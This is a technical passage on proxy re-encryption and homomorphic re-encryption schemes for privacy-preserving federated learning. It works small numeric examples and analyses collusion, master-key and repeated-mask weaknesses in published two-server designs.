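The delegatee knows $b = 5$ and the proxy knows $b/a = 9$. Dividing one by the other gives the delegator's private key:

$$a = \frac{b}{b/a} = 5 \cdot 9^{-1} = 5 \cdot 5 = 25 \equiv 3 \pmod{11}.$$

Longer keys do not help, because the delegatee recovers $a$ with a single division. With $a$, the delegatee can read every message ever encrypted for the delegator, including those the proxy never converted. If the re-encryption key is public, the delegatee doesn't need the proxy to do this. Blaze and colleagues acknowledged the problem and required the two users to trust each other. That may be acceptable between coworkers who forward each other's mail, but it is a lot to ask of rival hospitals.

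Together, the delegator and the proxy can compute the delegatee's private key by multiplying 3 by 9 to get 27, which is 5 modulo 11. The proxy can also invert 9 modulo 11 to get 5, then turn the converted ciphertext back into the original by computing $4^5 \bmod 23 = 12$. A scheme that allows this is bidirectional, meaning that permission to convert from one key to another also permits the reverse. Re-encryption keys can be chained too. If a third user has the private key 7, the proxy's key from the second user to the third is $7/5 = 8$ modulo 11. Multiplying 9 by 8 gives 72, which is 6 modulo 11. This equals $7/3$, the key from the first user to the third, so the proxy can convert the first user's messages for the third without any agreement between those two users.

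A one-way (unidirectional) scheme allows conversion only from delegator to delegatee. Blaze and colleagues could not find one. *Proxy Cryptography Revisited* (Ivan and Dodis, 2003) formally defined one-way and two-way schemes, and built one-way schemes by splitting the delegator's private key $s$ into $s_1 + s_2$. The proxy gets $s_1$ and the delegatee gets $s_2$. Given a ciphertext $(m g^{sr}, g^r)$, the proxy divides the first part by $(g^r)^{s_1}$, and the delegatee then divides the result by $(g^r)^{s_2}$ to recover $m$. However, the delegatee has to store another secret for every delegator, and the proxy and delegatee can recover $s$ by adding their shares.

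### One-way conversion with pairings

Ateniese, Fu and colleagues (2005), in *Improved Proxy Re-Encryption Schemes with Applications to Secure Distributed Storage*, solved the storage problem and part of the collusion problem. They used a pairing, a function $e$ that takes two elements of one group and returns an element of another, so that

$$e(g^x, g^y) = Z^{xy}, \qquad \text{where } Z = e(g, g).$$

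A pairing multiplies two hidden exponents without revealing either. It can do so only once, because the output is in a group that the pairing does not accept as input.

The re-encryption key is now $g^{b/a}$ instead of $b/a$. The delegator computes it alone, by raising the delegatee's public key $g^b$ to the power $1/a$. A sender chooses between two kinds of ciphertext:

$$\text{convertible: } (g^{ar},\; m Z^r) \qquad\qquad \text{not convertible: } (Z^{ar},\; m Z^r).$$

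To convert, the proxy computes $e(g^{ar}, g^{b/a}) = Z^{br}$. The delegatee raises this to the power $1/b$ to get $Z^r$, and divides.

If the delegatee and the proxy collude, they can raise $g^{b/a}$ to the power $1/b$ to get $g^{1/a}$. Pairing this with $g^{ar}$ gives $Z^r$, so they can open every convertible ciphertext addressed to the delegator. They cannot extract the delegator's private key $a$, because that would require computing a discrete logarithm, so any signatures made with that key remain protected. They also cannot open ciphertexts that the sender did not make convertible, because $Z^{ar}$ is not a valid input to the pairing.

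This protection is limited in federated learning, because a participant must make its local updates convertible for the proxy to use them, and colluders can decrypt convertible ciphertexts. The colluders can also give $g^{1/a}$ to somebody else, who can then decrypt without their help. Ateniese and colleagues give the example of a hospital that lets a pharmacy read its files and may need a guarantee that the pharmacy cannot pass this access on. They knew of no scheme that could guarantee this, and considered it the main open problem.

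One-way conversion is more useful against a delegator who colludes with the proxy. Raising $g^{b/a}$ to the power $a$ only gives $g^b$, which is already public. So if many participants delegate to one receiver, a dishonest participant and the proxy together learn nothing about the receiver's private key.

A second pairing scheme in the same work gives each user two private numbers and rests on more standard assumptions. The security proof in the 2006 journal version covers an attacker who holds all the re-encryption keys and any number of users' private keys, provided that the target never delegated to any of those users. *What about Bob?* (Cohen, 2017) showed that the usual definition, security against chosen-plaintext attacks, gives weak protection against delegatees. A scheme can satisfy it and still let the delegatee compute the delegator's private key from a single honestly converted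 ciphertext, and at least one published scheme had this kind of weakness. Cohen proposed a stricter definition and showed that two existing schemes meet it. In federated learning a delegatee may receive converted ciphertexts in every round, so designers should look for a proof under the stricter definition.

The 1998 scheme and the pairing schemes cannot add encrypted messages as they stand, because multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies the messages. Derler, Ramacher and Slamanig (2017), in *Homomorphic Proxy Re-Authenticators and Applications to Verifiable Multi-User Data Aggregation*, fixed this for the second pairing scheme by encrypting $Z^m$ instead of $m$, since $Z^{m_1} \cdot Z^{m_2} = Z^{m_1 + m_2}$. Decryption then returns $Z^m$, and the receiver has to search for $m$. The search is practical for sums up to millions or billions but infeasible for a Paillier-sized message with dozens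 of packed weights, so each ciphertext can carry only one weight or a few very short ones.

### Why Paillier's scheme does not convert

Paillier's scheme has plenty of room for packing, but the 1998 trick does not work on it. The trick requires both users' ciphertexts to be numbers modulo the same $p$, with the private keys appearing only as exponents. A Paillier ciphertext, $g^m r^n \bmod n^2$, has no private exponent to replace. The private key comes from the factors of $n$, and every user has a different $n$.

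In the earlier example with modulus 35, 683 was a ciphertext of the update 3. Raising 683 to any power modulo $35^2$ only gives a ciphertext of some multiple of 3 under the same key. A user whose modulus is 77 would decrypt 683 to 23 instead of 3. No re-encryption key of the form $b/a$ can convert a ciphertext from one modulus to the other.

If everyone used the same $n$, they would in effect share one private key again, because $\lambda$ decrypts every ciphertext on that modulus. Blaze and colleagues had a similar problem with RSA, where a common modulus was already known to be insecure, although it looked like the obvious way to convert ciphertexts between keys.

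### Separate keys on a shared modulus

Bresson, Catalano and Pointcheval (2003), in *A Simple Public-Key Cryptosystem with a Double Trapdoor Decryption Mechanism*, described a variant in which users can share $n$ and still have different private keys. It builds on earlier work by Cramer and Shoup. All users also share a number $g$. Each picks a private $a$ and publishes $h = g^a \bmod n^2$. The ciphertext has two parts:

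$$C = (1 + mn) \cdot h^r, \qquad D = g^r \pmod{n^2}.$$

The factor $1 + mn$ holds the message as in Paillier's scheme, but the mask is now $h^r$. Anyone who knows $a$ can compute $C / D^a = 1 + mn$ and recover $m$ without knowing the factors of $n$. Messages can be as large as in Paillier's scheme, so packing still works, but the ciphertext is twice as long.

Ciphertexts under the same $h$ can be added by multiplying them part by part. They can also be converted to another user's key $b$. The quotient $b/a$ is awkward here, since inverting an exponent requires the order of the group, and computing that takes the factors of $n$. The difference $b - a$ works instead:

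$$C \cdot D^{\,b-a} = (1 + mn) \cdot g^{ar} \cdot g^{(b-a)r} = (1 + mn) \cdot g^{br}.$$

Take $n = 35$ again, with $g = 4$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, so that $h = 64$. Two participants encrypt the updates 5 and 9 under $h$:

| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Update 5, with $r = 2$ | 596 | 16 |
| Update 9, with $r = 3$ | 554 | 64 |
| Product modulo 1225 | 659 | 1024 |
| Converted with $b - a = 2$ | 109 | 1024 |

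The receiver computes $1024^5 \bmod 1225 = 599$ and divides 109 by 599 modulo 1225 to get 491. Since $491 = 1 + 14 \cdot 35$, the sum is 14.

A colluding proxy and receiver can recover $a$ by subtracting $b - a$ from $b$, much as they could by division in the 1998 scheme. Ateniese and colleagues considered a closely related version, with $a$ split between proxy and delegatee, and called it safe against collusion because the colluders learn $a$ but not the factors of $n$. This reasoning holds when users each have their own modulus and keep its factors as a stronger secret. In a federation with a shared modulus, participants must not know the factors, so a participant's only secret is $a$.

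### The master key

Anyone who knows the factors of $n$ can decrypt every ciphertext under every public key that uses that modulus. Bresson and colleagues presented this as a feature, since the head of a group may want to read members' messages and users sometimes lose their keys.

Anyone who has the factors can compute $\lambda$, as in Paillier's scheme. For any $u$ that shares no factor with $n$, the power $u^\lambda$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $n$. It can therefore be written as

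$$u^\lambda = 1 + n \cdot \ell(u) \pmod{n^2}$$

for some number $\ell(u)$ below $n$. Multiplying $1 + nx$ by $1 + ny$ gives $1 + n(x+y)$ modulo $n^2$, so $\ell(uv) = \ell(u) + \ell(v)$ modulo $n$. In other words, $\ell$ behaves like a logarithm, and anyone who knows $\lambda$ can compute it. For the public key and the two parts of a ciphertext it gives

$$\ell(h) = a\,\ell(g), \qquad \ell(D) = r\,\ell(g), \qquad \ell(C) = \lambda m + a r\,\ell(g) \pmod n.$$

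The unwanted term $ar\,\ell(g)$ equals $\ell(h)\,\ell(D)/\ell(g)$, and so

$$m = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\ell(C) - \frac{\ell(h)\,\ell(D)}{\ell(g)}\right) \bmod n.$$

This formula does not use the participant's private key. For the example ciphertext $(596, 16)$, $\lambda = 12$ gives $\ell(C) = 29$, $\ell(h) = 2$, $\ell(D) = 13$ and $\ell(g) = 24$. Modulo 35, $\ell(h)\ell(D)/\ell(g) = 26/24 \equiv 4$, so the formula gives $(29 - 4)/12 \equiv 5$, which is the first participant's update.

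So whoever generated $n$ can read every local update unless they destroyed its factors, and participants cannot check whether they did. Issuing new private keys on the same modulus does not prevent this. The parties can instead generate $n$ jointly so that none of them learns its factors, but this makes the setup more complicated.

A receiver that decrypts ciphertexts without checking them may also reveal the factors of the modulus. *Security analysis and improvement of a double-trapdoor encryption scheme* describes attacks on the 2003 scheme in which the attacker chooses ciphertexts, sees their decryptions, and uses them to calculate the private key or factor the modulus. An aggregator that sends ciphertexts to a receiver and gets the decrypted model back is well placed to try this. Receivers should therefore reject malformed ciphertexts. They can detect these when decrypting with $a$, because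 $C/D^a$ then does not leave remainder 1 when divided by $n$.

### Adding first or converting first

Re-encryption can come after the addition or before it, and the order affects both the cost and who can read what.

If the aggregator adds first, all participants encrypt under one common public key, and the proxy converts only the total, once for each recipient. Somebody has to hold the common private key at least long enough to create the re-encryption keys, and whoever holds it can decrypt every upload. If the participants are the recipients and the scheme is two-way, any one of them can also work out the common private key with the proxy's help. In that case, a federation whose aggregator is also the proxy is no better protected against a dishonest participant than Phong and colleagues' system with its shared private key.

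If the proxy converts the updates before adding them, each participant encrypts under its own public key and supplies one re-encryption key for converting its update to the receiver's key. Newcomers do not affect anyone else's keys, and the proxy can add whatever arrives when participants drop out. But in this arrangement, the 1998 scheme exposes private keys if a participant colludes with the proxy. Suppose the receiver has the private key $b = 5$ and two participants have the private keys 3 and 2, so the proxy holds the re-encryption keys $5/3 = 9$ and $5/2 = 8$ modulo 11. If the second participant colludes with the proxy, they can multiply 2 by 8 to get 16, or 5 modulo 11, which is the receiver's private key. Dividing 5 by 9 then gives 3, the other participant's private key. The receiver could prevent this by using a separate key pair for each participant, but then the converted updates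 would be under different keys and could not be added. One-way schemes avoid the problem.

| | Add, then convert | Convert, then add |
|---|---|---|
| Participants encrypt under | One common key | Their own keys |
| Re-encryption keys | One per recipient | One per participant |
| Conversions for 100 participants and one receiver | 1 per ciphertext position | 100 per ciphertext position |
| Who can read a single update with the proxy's help | Any recipient | The receiver, and in the 1998 scheme any participant |

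When all 100 participants want the total encrypted under their own keys, adding first also takes 100 conversions, one for each participant. Converting first leaves the total encrypted under the receiver's key, so the receiver has to decrypt it and pass it on. The 1998 scheme would allow a second conversion, from the receiver's key back to each participant's, but the 2005 schemes would not, because they can convert a ciphertext only once.

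Rabaninejad, Bakas and colleagues (2023), in *A Secure Bandwidth-Efficient Treatment for Dropout-Resistant Time-Series Data Aggregation*, timed the second order, which converts each ciphertext before adding, with a pairing scheme on a desktop computer. With 1,500 users sending one value each, conversion took 2.68 seconds, and adding and decrypting took 0.02 seconds. At that speed, converting the 109,386 weights and biases of Phong and colleagues' digit network for 100 participants would take about five and a half hours per round. Converting only the total would take a little over three minutes. The timings include authentication tags, and the work is easy to spread over several machines, but the order still matters for larger networks.

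In this design the aggregator is also the receiver, so it could decrypt each converted value before adding. To prevent this, the proxy adds random masks that cancel in the total, and Rabaninejad and colleagues assume that the proxy and the aggregator do not collude. Even under that assumption the design leaks. Each user attaches a tag so that a data analyst can check the total, and after conversion the aggregator receives, for each user,

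$$g^{k(x + e + H)} \quad\text{and}\quad g^e,$$

where $x$ is the user's value, $k$ is the aggregator's private key, $e$ is random and $H$ is a hash that the aggregator can compute. It raises the first number to the power $1/k$, divides by $g^e$ and $g^H$, and has $g^x$. A meter reading or a rounded weight has a limited range, so the aggregator can try values of $x$ until one fits. The security proof examines only the ciphertexts and misses this. The proxy could close the gap by multiplying the converted tags together before forwarding them, since the analyst needs only their product.

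### Converting a single update

The proxy can also cheat without recovering any key. In the shared-modulus scheme, as in Paillier's, the product of two ciphertexts has the same form as a single encryption of $m_1 + m_2$, here with random value $r_1 + r_2$. The number of updates in a ciphertext therefore can't be determined from its form, and the re-encryption key converts any ciphertext under the delegator's key, including one that holds a single update. Both points also hold for the additive pairing scheme.

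In the example, the proxy is supposed to convert the total, $(659, 1024)$. A dishonest proxy can instead take the first participant's upload, $(596, 16)$, compute $596 \cdot 16^2 \bmod 1225 = 676$, and send $(676, 16)$ to a colluding receiver. The receiver computes $16^5 \bmod 1225 = 1201$, divides 676 by it modulo 1225, and gets $176 = 1 + 5 \cdot 35$, so the update is 5. The proxy can still convert the correct total for everyone else, so they don't notice. One-way schemes don't prevent this attack, because they protect the delegator's private key, which the attack doesn't need. Masks don't help either when the same proxy draws them.

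The aggregator can learn a participant's value even from an honest receiver, if the receiver sends the decrypted result back. In a federation of two, an aggregator that is also the proxy can square both parts of the first upload before converting it, which doubles the encrypted value. The receiver then decrypts 10, a plausible total, and the aggregator halves it to recover the first participant's value. Authenticators like those of Derler and colleagues let the receiver verify that the result is the agreed function of the values the participants sent. An honest receiver can use them to catch this attack, but a colluding receiver would skip the check.

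Moving the re-encryption key to a separate, honest proxy is not enough to protect individual uploads. If the aggregator does the adding and sends the proxy only the result, it can send one participant's upload and call it the total. The proxy cannot detect the substitution and will convert the upload for the aggregator's accomplice. To prevent this, the proxy has to receive all the uploads and repeat the addition, which takes little computation compared with conversion. It also has to check the participants' signatures, because otherwise the aggregator could combine one participant's upload with encrypted values of its own choosing and subtract those values afterwards.

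## Two servers that re-encrypt Paillier-type updates in turn

In the shared-modulus scheme of Bresson and colleagues, a proxy that colludes with the receiver can compute the sender's private key from the re-encryption key $b - a$. Ding, Yan and Deng (2017), in *Encrypted data processing with Homomorphic Re-Encryption*, avoided giving anyone such a value by dividing the conversion between two servers, each with its own private exponent. They intended it for cloud databases, where a researcher might want the sum of many patients' encrypted readings. Two years later, *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning via Homomorphic Re-Encryption* applied the method to federated learning, so that one dishonest participant could no longer expose everyone's updates, as it can when all participants share a key.

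In the 2019 system, participants send encrypted gradients to a key transform server, which does half of the conversion and passes the result to the aggregator. The aggregator does the other half, adds the gradients to the stored weights and lets participants download the result. The paper assumes that every party is honest-but-curious and that the two servers belong to competing companies and do not collude. Either server may collude with a participant. The paper claims that the server still learns nothing about the other participants' data, but the formulas contradict this claim.

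### One gradient, from upload to download

The key transform server picks two large primes, multiplies them to get $n$, and publishes $n$ and a number $g$. It also picks a private exponent $a$ and publishes $g^a$, while the aggregator picks $b$ and publishes $g^b$. All powers of $g$ are modulo $n^2$. Each server can compute the joint public key $g^{ab}$ by raising the other's public key to its own private exponent, without learning the other's exponent. Each participant has a private key $s$ and a public key $g^s$.

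A gradient then goes through five steps:

1. The participant multiplies the gradient by the negative learning rate, rounds the result to a whole number $m$, picks a random $r$ and encrypts $m$ under the joint key:
$$C = (1 + mn)\, g^{abr}, \qquad D = g^r.$$
2. The key transform server leaves $C$ alone. It computes $h_1$, a hash of $g^{as}$, and replaces $D$ with $D_1 = D^a g^{h_1}$.
3. The aggregator computes $h_2$, a hash of $g^{bs}$, and replaces $D_1$ with
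$$D_2 = D_1^{\,b}\, g^{h_2} = g^{abr} \cdot M, \qquad \text{where } M = g^{b h_1 + h_2}.$$
4. The aggregator adds the gradient to the stored weight by multiplying the two ciphertexts part by part.
5. The participant downloads the new weight. It can compute $g^{as}$ and $g^{bs}$ from the servers' public keys and its own private key, so it can also compute both hashes and the mask $M$. It multiplies $C$ by $M$ and divides by $D_2$, which should leave $1 + mn$.

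The hashes tie the result to one participant, since computing $h_1$ requires either $a$ or $s$ and computing $h_2$ requires either $b$ or $s$. No one holds the joint private key $ab$ as long as the servers do not share their exponents.

For a small example, take $n = 35$ and $g = 4$ again, with $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, so the joint key is $4^{15} \equiv 1149 \pmod{1225}$. Suppose the participant's hashes are $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 3$, which makes the mask $M = 4^{13} \equiv 914$. The stored weight is 9 and the participant wants to add 5 to it:

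| | Weight 9, with $r = 3$ | Change 5, with $r = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted under the joint key | (134, 64) | (1051, 16) |
| After the key transform server | (134, 1129) | (1051, 611) |
| After the aggregator | (134, 186) | (1051, 739) |

Decrypting the change alone works. The participant computes $1051 \cdot 914 / 739 \equiv 176 \pmod{1225}$, and $176 = 1 + 5 \cdot 35$.

### Each participant trains one part of the network

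The 2019 system splits the network into one part per participant, whereas in federated averaging every participant trains the whole network. Participant $i$ computes gradients for part $i$ from its own data, and the aggregator stores part $i$ in a form only participant $i$ can decrypt. A weight that connects neurons in two different parts is called a crossing weight and belongs to the higher-numbered of the two participants.

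For a weight inside part $i$, the aggregator adds participant $i$'s encrypted gradient to a weight that only participant $i$ can read, so the participant could compute the sum itself and send nothing. Federated averaging needs an aggregator to combine different participants' updates, but the 2019 system can combine them only at the crossing weights.

The published steps also don't explain how a participant computes its gradient. The effect of one weight on the error depends on the layers before and after it, which may lie in other parts of the model. After the first round, those parts are encrypted under other participants' keys. When a company splits a large network across its own machines, the machines pass each other the intermediate values they need. The 2019 protocol has no such messages, and unencrypted intermediate values could reveal the data behind them. At the end of training, each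 participant can decrypt only its own part and has to share it with the others before anyone has a complete model.

### Running times, traffic and accuracy

The experiment used the same digit network as Phong and colleagues, with layers of 784, 128, 64 and 10 neurons and 109,386 weights and biases, divided among ten participants. The modulus was 1024 bits long and the gradients had 32 bits of precision. The paper compares its running times for one update of the whole network with those of Phong and colleagues' lattice version:

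| Step | 2019 system | Phong and colleagues, lattice version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants encrypt | 1,112 ms | 899 ms |
| Key transform server converts | 630 ms | none |
| Aggregator converts | 615 ms | none |
| Aggregator adds | 2,251 ms | 279 ms |
| Participants decrypt | 584 ms | 785 ms |
| Total | 5,192 ms | 1,964 ms |

The total time is 2.6 times as long, but participants spend about the same time encrypting and decrypting in both systems. With ten participants sharing the work, each spends about 170 milliseconds per update. Computing the gradients took 1.3 milliseconds, so the encryption takes roughly 4,000 times as long as the training.

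Addition took more than three times as long as either conversion, although adding two ciphertexts takes two multiplications and converting one takes well over a hundred. The paper does not explain this discrepancy. Its finding that the aggregator does 55% of the work may therefore reflect the code more than the design.

The paper puts the traffic at six times that of unencrypted training. A ciphertext consists of two 2,048-bit numbers and holds a 1,024-bit message, which gives a factor of four. The data also travels over three links (participant to key transform server, key transform server to aggregator, aggregator to participant) instead of two, which raises the factor to six. But this count doesn't include the spare bits between packed values as overhead, although unencrypted training wouldn't send them. With 15 spare bits per value, as in Phong and colleagues' Paillier version, a message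 holds 21 gradients and the factor is about nine. Phong and colleagues' figure of 2.9 does count the spare bits as overhead, so the 2019 system sends about three times as much as theirs, while the paper says twice as much. Either factor is manageable for a network this small. By the paper's estimate, each update is 2.6 megabytes, which takes about 21 milliseconds to send on a gigabit connection.

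Accuracy was 97.1%, which the paper describes as slightly higher than Phong and colleagues' result and lists as a contribution. Re-encryption would not make a model more accurate, since both systems are meant to give participants the same weights as unencrypted training, apart from rounding. The difference probably comes from the training settings or chance.

The 1024-bit modulus and the 128-bit private exponents are both too short. The paper presents the exponent length as matching the security parameter of the lattice version, but standard methods can find a 128-bit exponent from its public key in about $2^{64}$ steps, the square root of the number of possibilities. This takes far less work than factoring the modulus, and an attacker who does it twice, for $a$ and for $b$, can decrypt every gradient. Ding and colleagues used 500-bit exponents by default. Longer exponents would be safer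 but would increase the running times above, because they slow down both conversions and decryption.

### The server that chose the primes

The key transform server generates $n$, so it knows the primes $p$ and $q$, which are a master key in this kind of scheme. It also receives every gradient while the gradient is still encrypted under the joint key. In the example, the server can apply the master-key formula to the participant's upload, (1051, 16), and get 5 without the aggregator's exponent or help from a participant.

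An erasure step would address this, but the 2019 paper does not include one, so a server that keeps the numbers it generated still counts as honest-but-curious. Ding and colleagues leave the point open because they do not specify who picks the two primes used to start key generation.

The security proof does not cover the problem either. It relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that nobody who sees $g^x$ and $g^y$ can tell $g^{xy}$ from a random power $g^z$. Bresson and colleagues had already shown that this assumption fails for anyone who knows the primes, because they can compute $x$, $y$ and $z$ modulo $n$ and check whether $xy$ equals $z$, which almost always gives the right answer. The proof therefore applies to outsiders, participants and the aggregator, but not to the key transform server, which knows the primes.

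The server could safely erase the primes, because no later step uses them. Even $g$ can be chosen without them, by squaring a random number. But participants would have to trust that the server had erased them. Having the two servers generate $n$ jointly is safer, and it matches the paper's assumption that the two companies do not collude.

### Adding ciphertexts also adds masks

Each converted ciphertext carries a copy of the mask $M$. When the aggregator multiplies $k$ of them, the product carries $k$ copies:

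$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} C_i = (1 + mn)\, g^{abR}, \qquad \prod_{i=1}^{k} D_{2,i} = g^{abR} \cdot M^k,$$

where $m$ is the sum of the messages and $R$ is the sum of the random exponents. The published decryption removes only one copy, which leaves $(1 + mn)/M^{k-1}$ instead of $1 + mn$.

In the example, the aggregator multiplies (134, 186) by (1051, 739) and gets (1184, 254). The participant follows the published formula and computes $1184 \cdot 914 / 254 \equiv 219$. The next step is to subtract 1 and divide by 35, but 218 is not a multiple of 35. Removing the mask twice gives $1184 \cdot 914^2 / 254 \equiv 491$, which is $1 + 14 \cdot 35$, so the new weight is 14, the correct value.

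With $L$ as in Paillier's decryption, the correct formula is therefore

$$m = L\!\left(\frac{C \cdot M^k}{D_2} \bmod n^2\right).$$

After $j$ updates, an ordinary weight contains its starting value and $j$ gradients, so $k = j + 1$. If a participant loses count, it can try successive values of $k$ until the result leaves remainder 1 when divided by $n$.

The paper offers a proof that converted ciphertexts can be added. It compares a converted encryption of $m_1 + m_2$, which contains one mask, with the product of two converted ciphertexts, which contains two, and claims they are equal because $g$ has maximal order. But they could be equal only if the extra factor were 1, and a $g$ of maximal order makes this about as unlikely as possible. The mistake probably comes from the notation of Ding and colleagues, who write an ordinary encryption under a user's public key and a converted ciphertext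 in the same way, and state the addition property for both at once. Their calculations use ordinary encryptions, for which the property holds.

The formula is easy to correct, but the error casts some doubt on the experiment. With the printed formula, participants would fail to decrypt their weights after the first update, and the network could not have reached 97.1% accuracy. Either the code removes the masks correctly and the paper describes it wrongly, or the accuracy figure comes from training without encryption.

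### A mask that never changes

A worse problem, which neither paper mentions, is that the mask $M$ depends only on three private keys, so a given participant's mask is the same for every weight and every round. The aggregator alone can work out enough of $M$ to read every gradient.

The key transform server chooses the starting weights and shares them with all parties. It also encrypts them and sends them through the same conversion as the gradients. The aggregator therefore has a converted ciphertext whose message it knows. In the example, it receives (134, 1129) for the starting weight 9, and proceeds as follows:

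1. It divides 134 by $1 + 9 \cdot 35 = 316$, which gives 799. This is the random factor $g^{abr}$.
2. It raises 1129 to its own private exponent, 5, and gets 424. This is the random factor times $g^{b h_1}$.
3. It divides 424 by 799 and gets 1201, which is $g^{b h_1}$.

With the number 1201, the aggregator can decrypt everything that the key transform server converts for this participant. When the gradient arrives as (1051, 611), the aggregator raises 611 to the power 5 to get 1026, divides that by 1201 to get the random factor 876, and divides 1051 by 876 to get $176 = 1 + 5 \cdot 35$. This gives it the gradient, 5, and every step is something an honest-but-curious party would do.

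Even someone who holds no key at all can learn a great deal from the downloads. Both parts of a converted ciphertext contain the same random factor, so dividing one by the other removes it:

$$\frac{C}{D_2} = \frac{1 + mn}{M}.$$

Two weights in the same download have the same number of masks, so dividing one of these quotients by the other also removes the masks. The result is $1 + (m_1 - m_2)n$, which reveals the difference between the weights to anyone. If the converted pairs for 5 and 9 in the example were in one download, an eavesdropper would compute $1051/739 \equiv 1059$ and $134/186 \equiv 1094$. Dividing 1059 by 1094 gives $1086 = 1 + 31 \cdot 35$, and 31 is equivalent to $5 - 9 = -4$ modulo 35.

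An eavesdropper who watches two consecutive downloads can also compare each weight with its earlier value to get the gradient masked by a single copy of $M$. Guessing one gradient correctly is then enough to reveal $M$ and all the other gradients. For example, the corner pixels in images of handwritten digits are always black, so the gradients of the weights attached to them are zero.

Participants could use secure channels to hide their downloads, but the paper counts not needing separate secure channels as an advantage over Phong and colleagues. Participants don't need them for uploads, since no participant can decrypt a ciphertext under the joint key, but they do need them for downloads.

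Ding and colleagues' original scheme is vulnerable to the same eavesdropper. They add an identifier to the hash, but it specifies only the type of operation, such as addition, so two totals sent to the same recipient have the same mask. If a hospital requests the sum of a group's readings before and after one patient joins, anyone who intercepts both results can compute the new patient's reading. Their security proof does not cover this case because it covers only one converted ciphertext at a time, although their attack model assumes an attacker who can listen to every channel.

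Changing the mask every time solves this problem, for instance by including the round and the position of the weight in the hash. The participant knows both, so it can still compute the mask. *Dual-Server Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Deep Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later two-server system that combines homomorphic encryption with masks built from random noise and many pseudorandom numbers expanded from a random seed.

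### Weights that connect two parts

Even if the system used fresh masks and nobody knew the primes, the crossing weights would still be a weak point. The paper is inconsistent about whose gradients update them. In its introduction to the training method, the participant who owns a crossing weight computes the gradient. In the protocol, however, the key transform server converts any gradient for a crossing weight to the owner's key, which is necessary only if someone else computed it.

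If owners compute these gradients themselves, nobody receives anyone else's gradient. But then each weight is trained on only one participant's data, so the participants are not combining their data in any useful sense.

When other participants contribute to an update, the owner can find the sum of their contributions by decrypting the weight before and after the update and subtracting its own contribution from the change. If only one other participant contributed, that sum is the participant's gradient, which the owner learns without colluding with anyone.

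By colluding with the aggregator, the owner can separate the contributions even when there are several. The aggregator receives each one individually from the key transform server, in the form $(C, D^a g^{h_1})$. The owner can compute $h_1$ from its own private key and give it to the aggregator, which then raises the second part to the power $b$, divides by $g^{b h_1}$ and reads the gradient as in the example above. For crossing weights, the paper is wrong to say that an aggregator colluding with one participant has "no knowledge about gradients of other learning participants".

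How much these gradients reveal depends on where the network is cut. For a single training example, the gradients of two weights into the same first-layer neuron are $\delta x_1$ and $\delta x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the inputs and $\delta$ is shared. Dividing them gives $x_1/x_2$. Without the gradient of the neuron's bias, the colluders cannot find $\delta$, so they recover the inputs only up to a common factor. For a photograph, they get the picture (or the portion of it that feeds the crossing weights) but not its brightness. With larger batches they get a blend of examples, as in the attacks on unencrypted gradients.

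Since crossing weights go to the higher-numbered participant, the last participant owns every crossing weight that touches its part, and the first owns none. A dishonest aggregator would therefore want to collude with the last participant. It may not need to persuade anyone, because a server can create a pseudonymous participant. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) make this point when criticizing shared-key schemes in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning*. Their survey sorts homomorphic schemes by whether the participants, the aggregator or several parties together hold the private key, but its discussion of these schemes does not cover the primes, the repeated masks or the crossing weights.

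### Adding before converting

Ding and colleagues' own addition procedure avoids the surplus masks. The aggregator multiplies all the uploads while they are under the joint key, and the two servers convert only the total. The total then carries a single mask, so decryption works as published. Unlike in the 2019 system, the aggregator performs its half of the conversion first. An access control server, which checks whether the recipient may have the result, performs the other half.

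This procedure would also work for ordinary federated averaging. Every participant would train the whole network and encrypt its update under the joint key, and the servers would convert the total once for each participant. The network would have no crossing weights, and no participant would receive another's individual gradient. With fresh masks and a jointly generated modulus, the known attacks by a single honest-but-curious server would fail, though the modified scheme would need a new security proof.

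In the 2019 running times, the two servers together took 1.25 seconds to convert all 109,386 values once, so ten participants would need about 12.5 seconds of conversion per round. Fresh masks require another exponentiation per ciphertext at each server, which could double the conversion time. Each participant would handle the whole network instead of a tenth of it, so its encryption and decryption would take about 1.7 seconds instead of 0.17, plus the time to compute the fresh masks. This is manageable for a small network, but image networks with a hundred times as many weights would need more than 20 minutes of conversion per round, and safer key lengths would add to that.

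The servers can still decrypt everything if they pool $a$ and $b$. A dishonest aggregator can also still pass off a single upload as the total, because the access control server receives only the result. Ding and colleagues rule out both attacks by assuming that the servers neither collude with each other nor depart from the protocol.

They also allow for participants who trust different access control servers. Suppose two hospitals have chosen different servers, so their updates $m_1$ and $m_2$ are encrypted under different joint keys and cannot be added directly. The aggregator picks a random number $o$, adds it to the first encrypted update and subtracts it from the second. One access control server then decrypts $m_1 + o$, the other decrypts $m_2 - o$, and each encrypts its result under the recipient's public key. When the aggregator multiplies these ciphertexts, $o$ cancels and the recipient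 gets $m_1 + m_2$.

This could suit a consortium that spans several countries, but it weakens the protection against collusion. Both new ciphertexts pass through the aggregator, and the recipient can decrypt them. If the aggregator and the recipient collude, the recipient can decrypt $m_1 + o$ and the aggregator can subtract $o$ to recover the first hospital's update. Summing the updates under each access control server beforehand would limit the leak to group totals, provided each group has at least two members.

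### Encrypting medical records instead of updates

In *Privacy-Preserving federated learning in medical diagnosis with homomorphic re-Encryption*, Ku, Susilo and colleagues use homomorphic re-encryption for people who record health data on connected devices. The devices encrypt the data and upload it, a fog node (a computer between the devices and the central server) collects it, and the server aggregates and re-encrypts it. Training uses batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples in each step. Ku and colleagues report that their scheme can complete training while protecting both the user data and the local models.

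This scheme encrypts the users' data itself, whereas the 2019 system encrypts only gradients. The records leave the device, so a flaw in the encryption would expose them directly, without gradient inversion. But a wearable device has very little to do, because it only encrypts its readings and doesn't train a model.

Encrypting the records also makes training harder, because computing a gradient involves multiplying the inputs by the error. Either some party decrypts the records before training, or the system has to multiply encrypted values, which additively homomorphic encryption alone cannot do. Ding and colleagues use two servers to multiply encrypted values. To compute $m_1 m_2$, the aggregator multiplies the encrypted values by random numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$. The access control server decrypts $c_1 m_1$ and $c_2 m_2$, multiplies them and encrypts the product for the recipient. The recipient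 also gets an encryption of $1/(c_1 c_2)$ modulo $n$, decrypts both ciphertexts and multiplies the results to obtain $m_1 m_2$.

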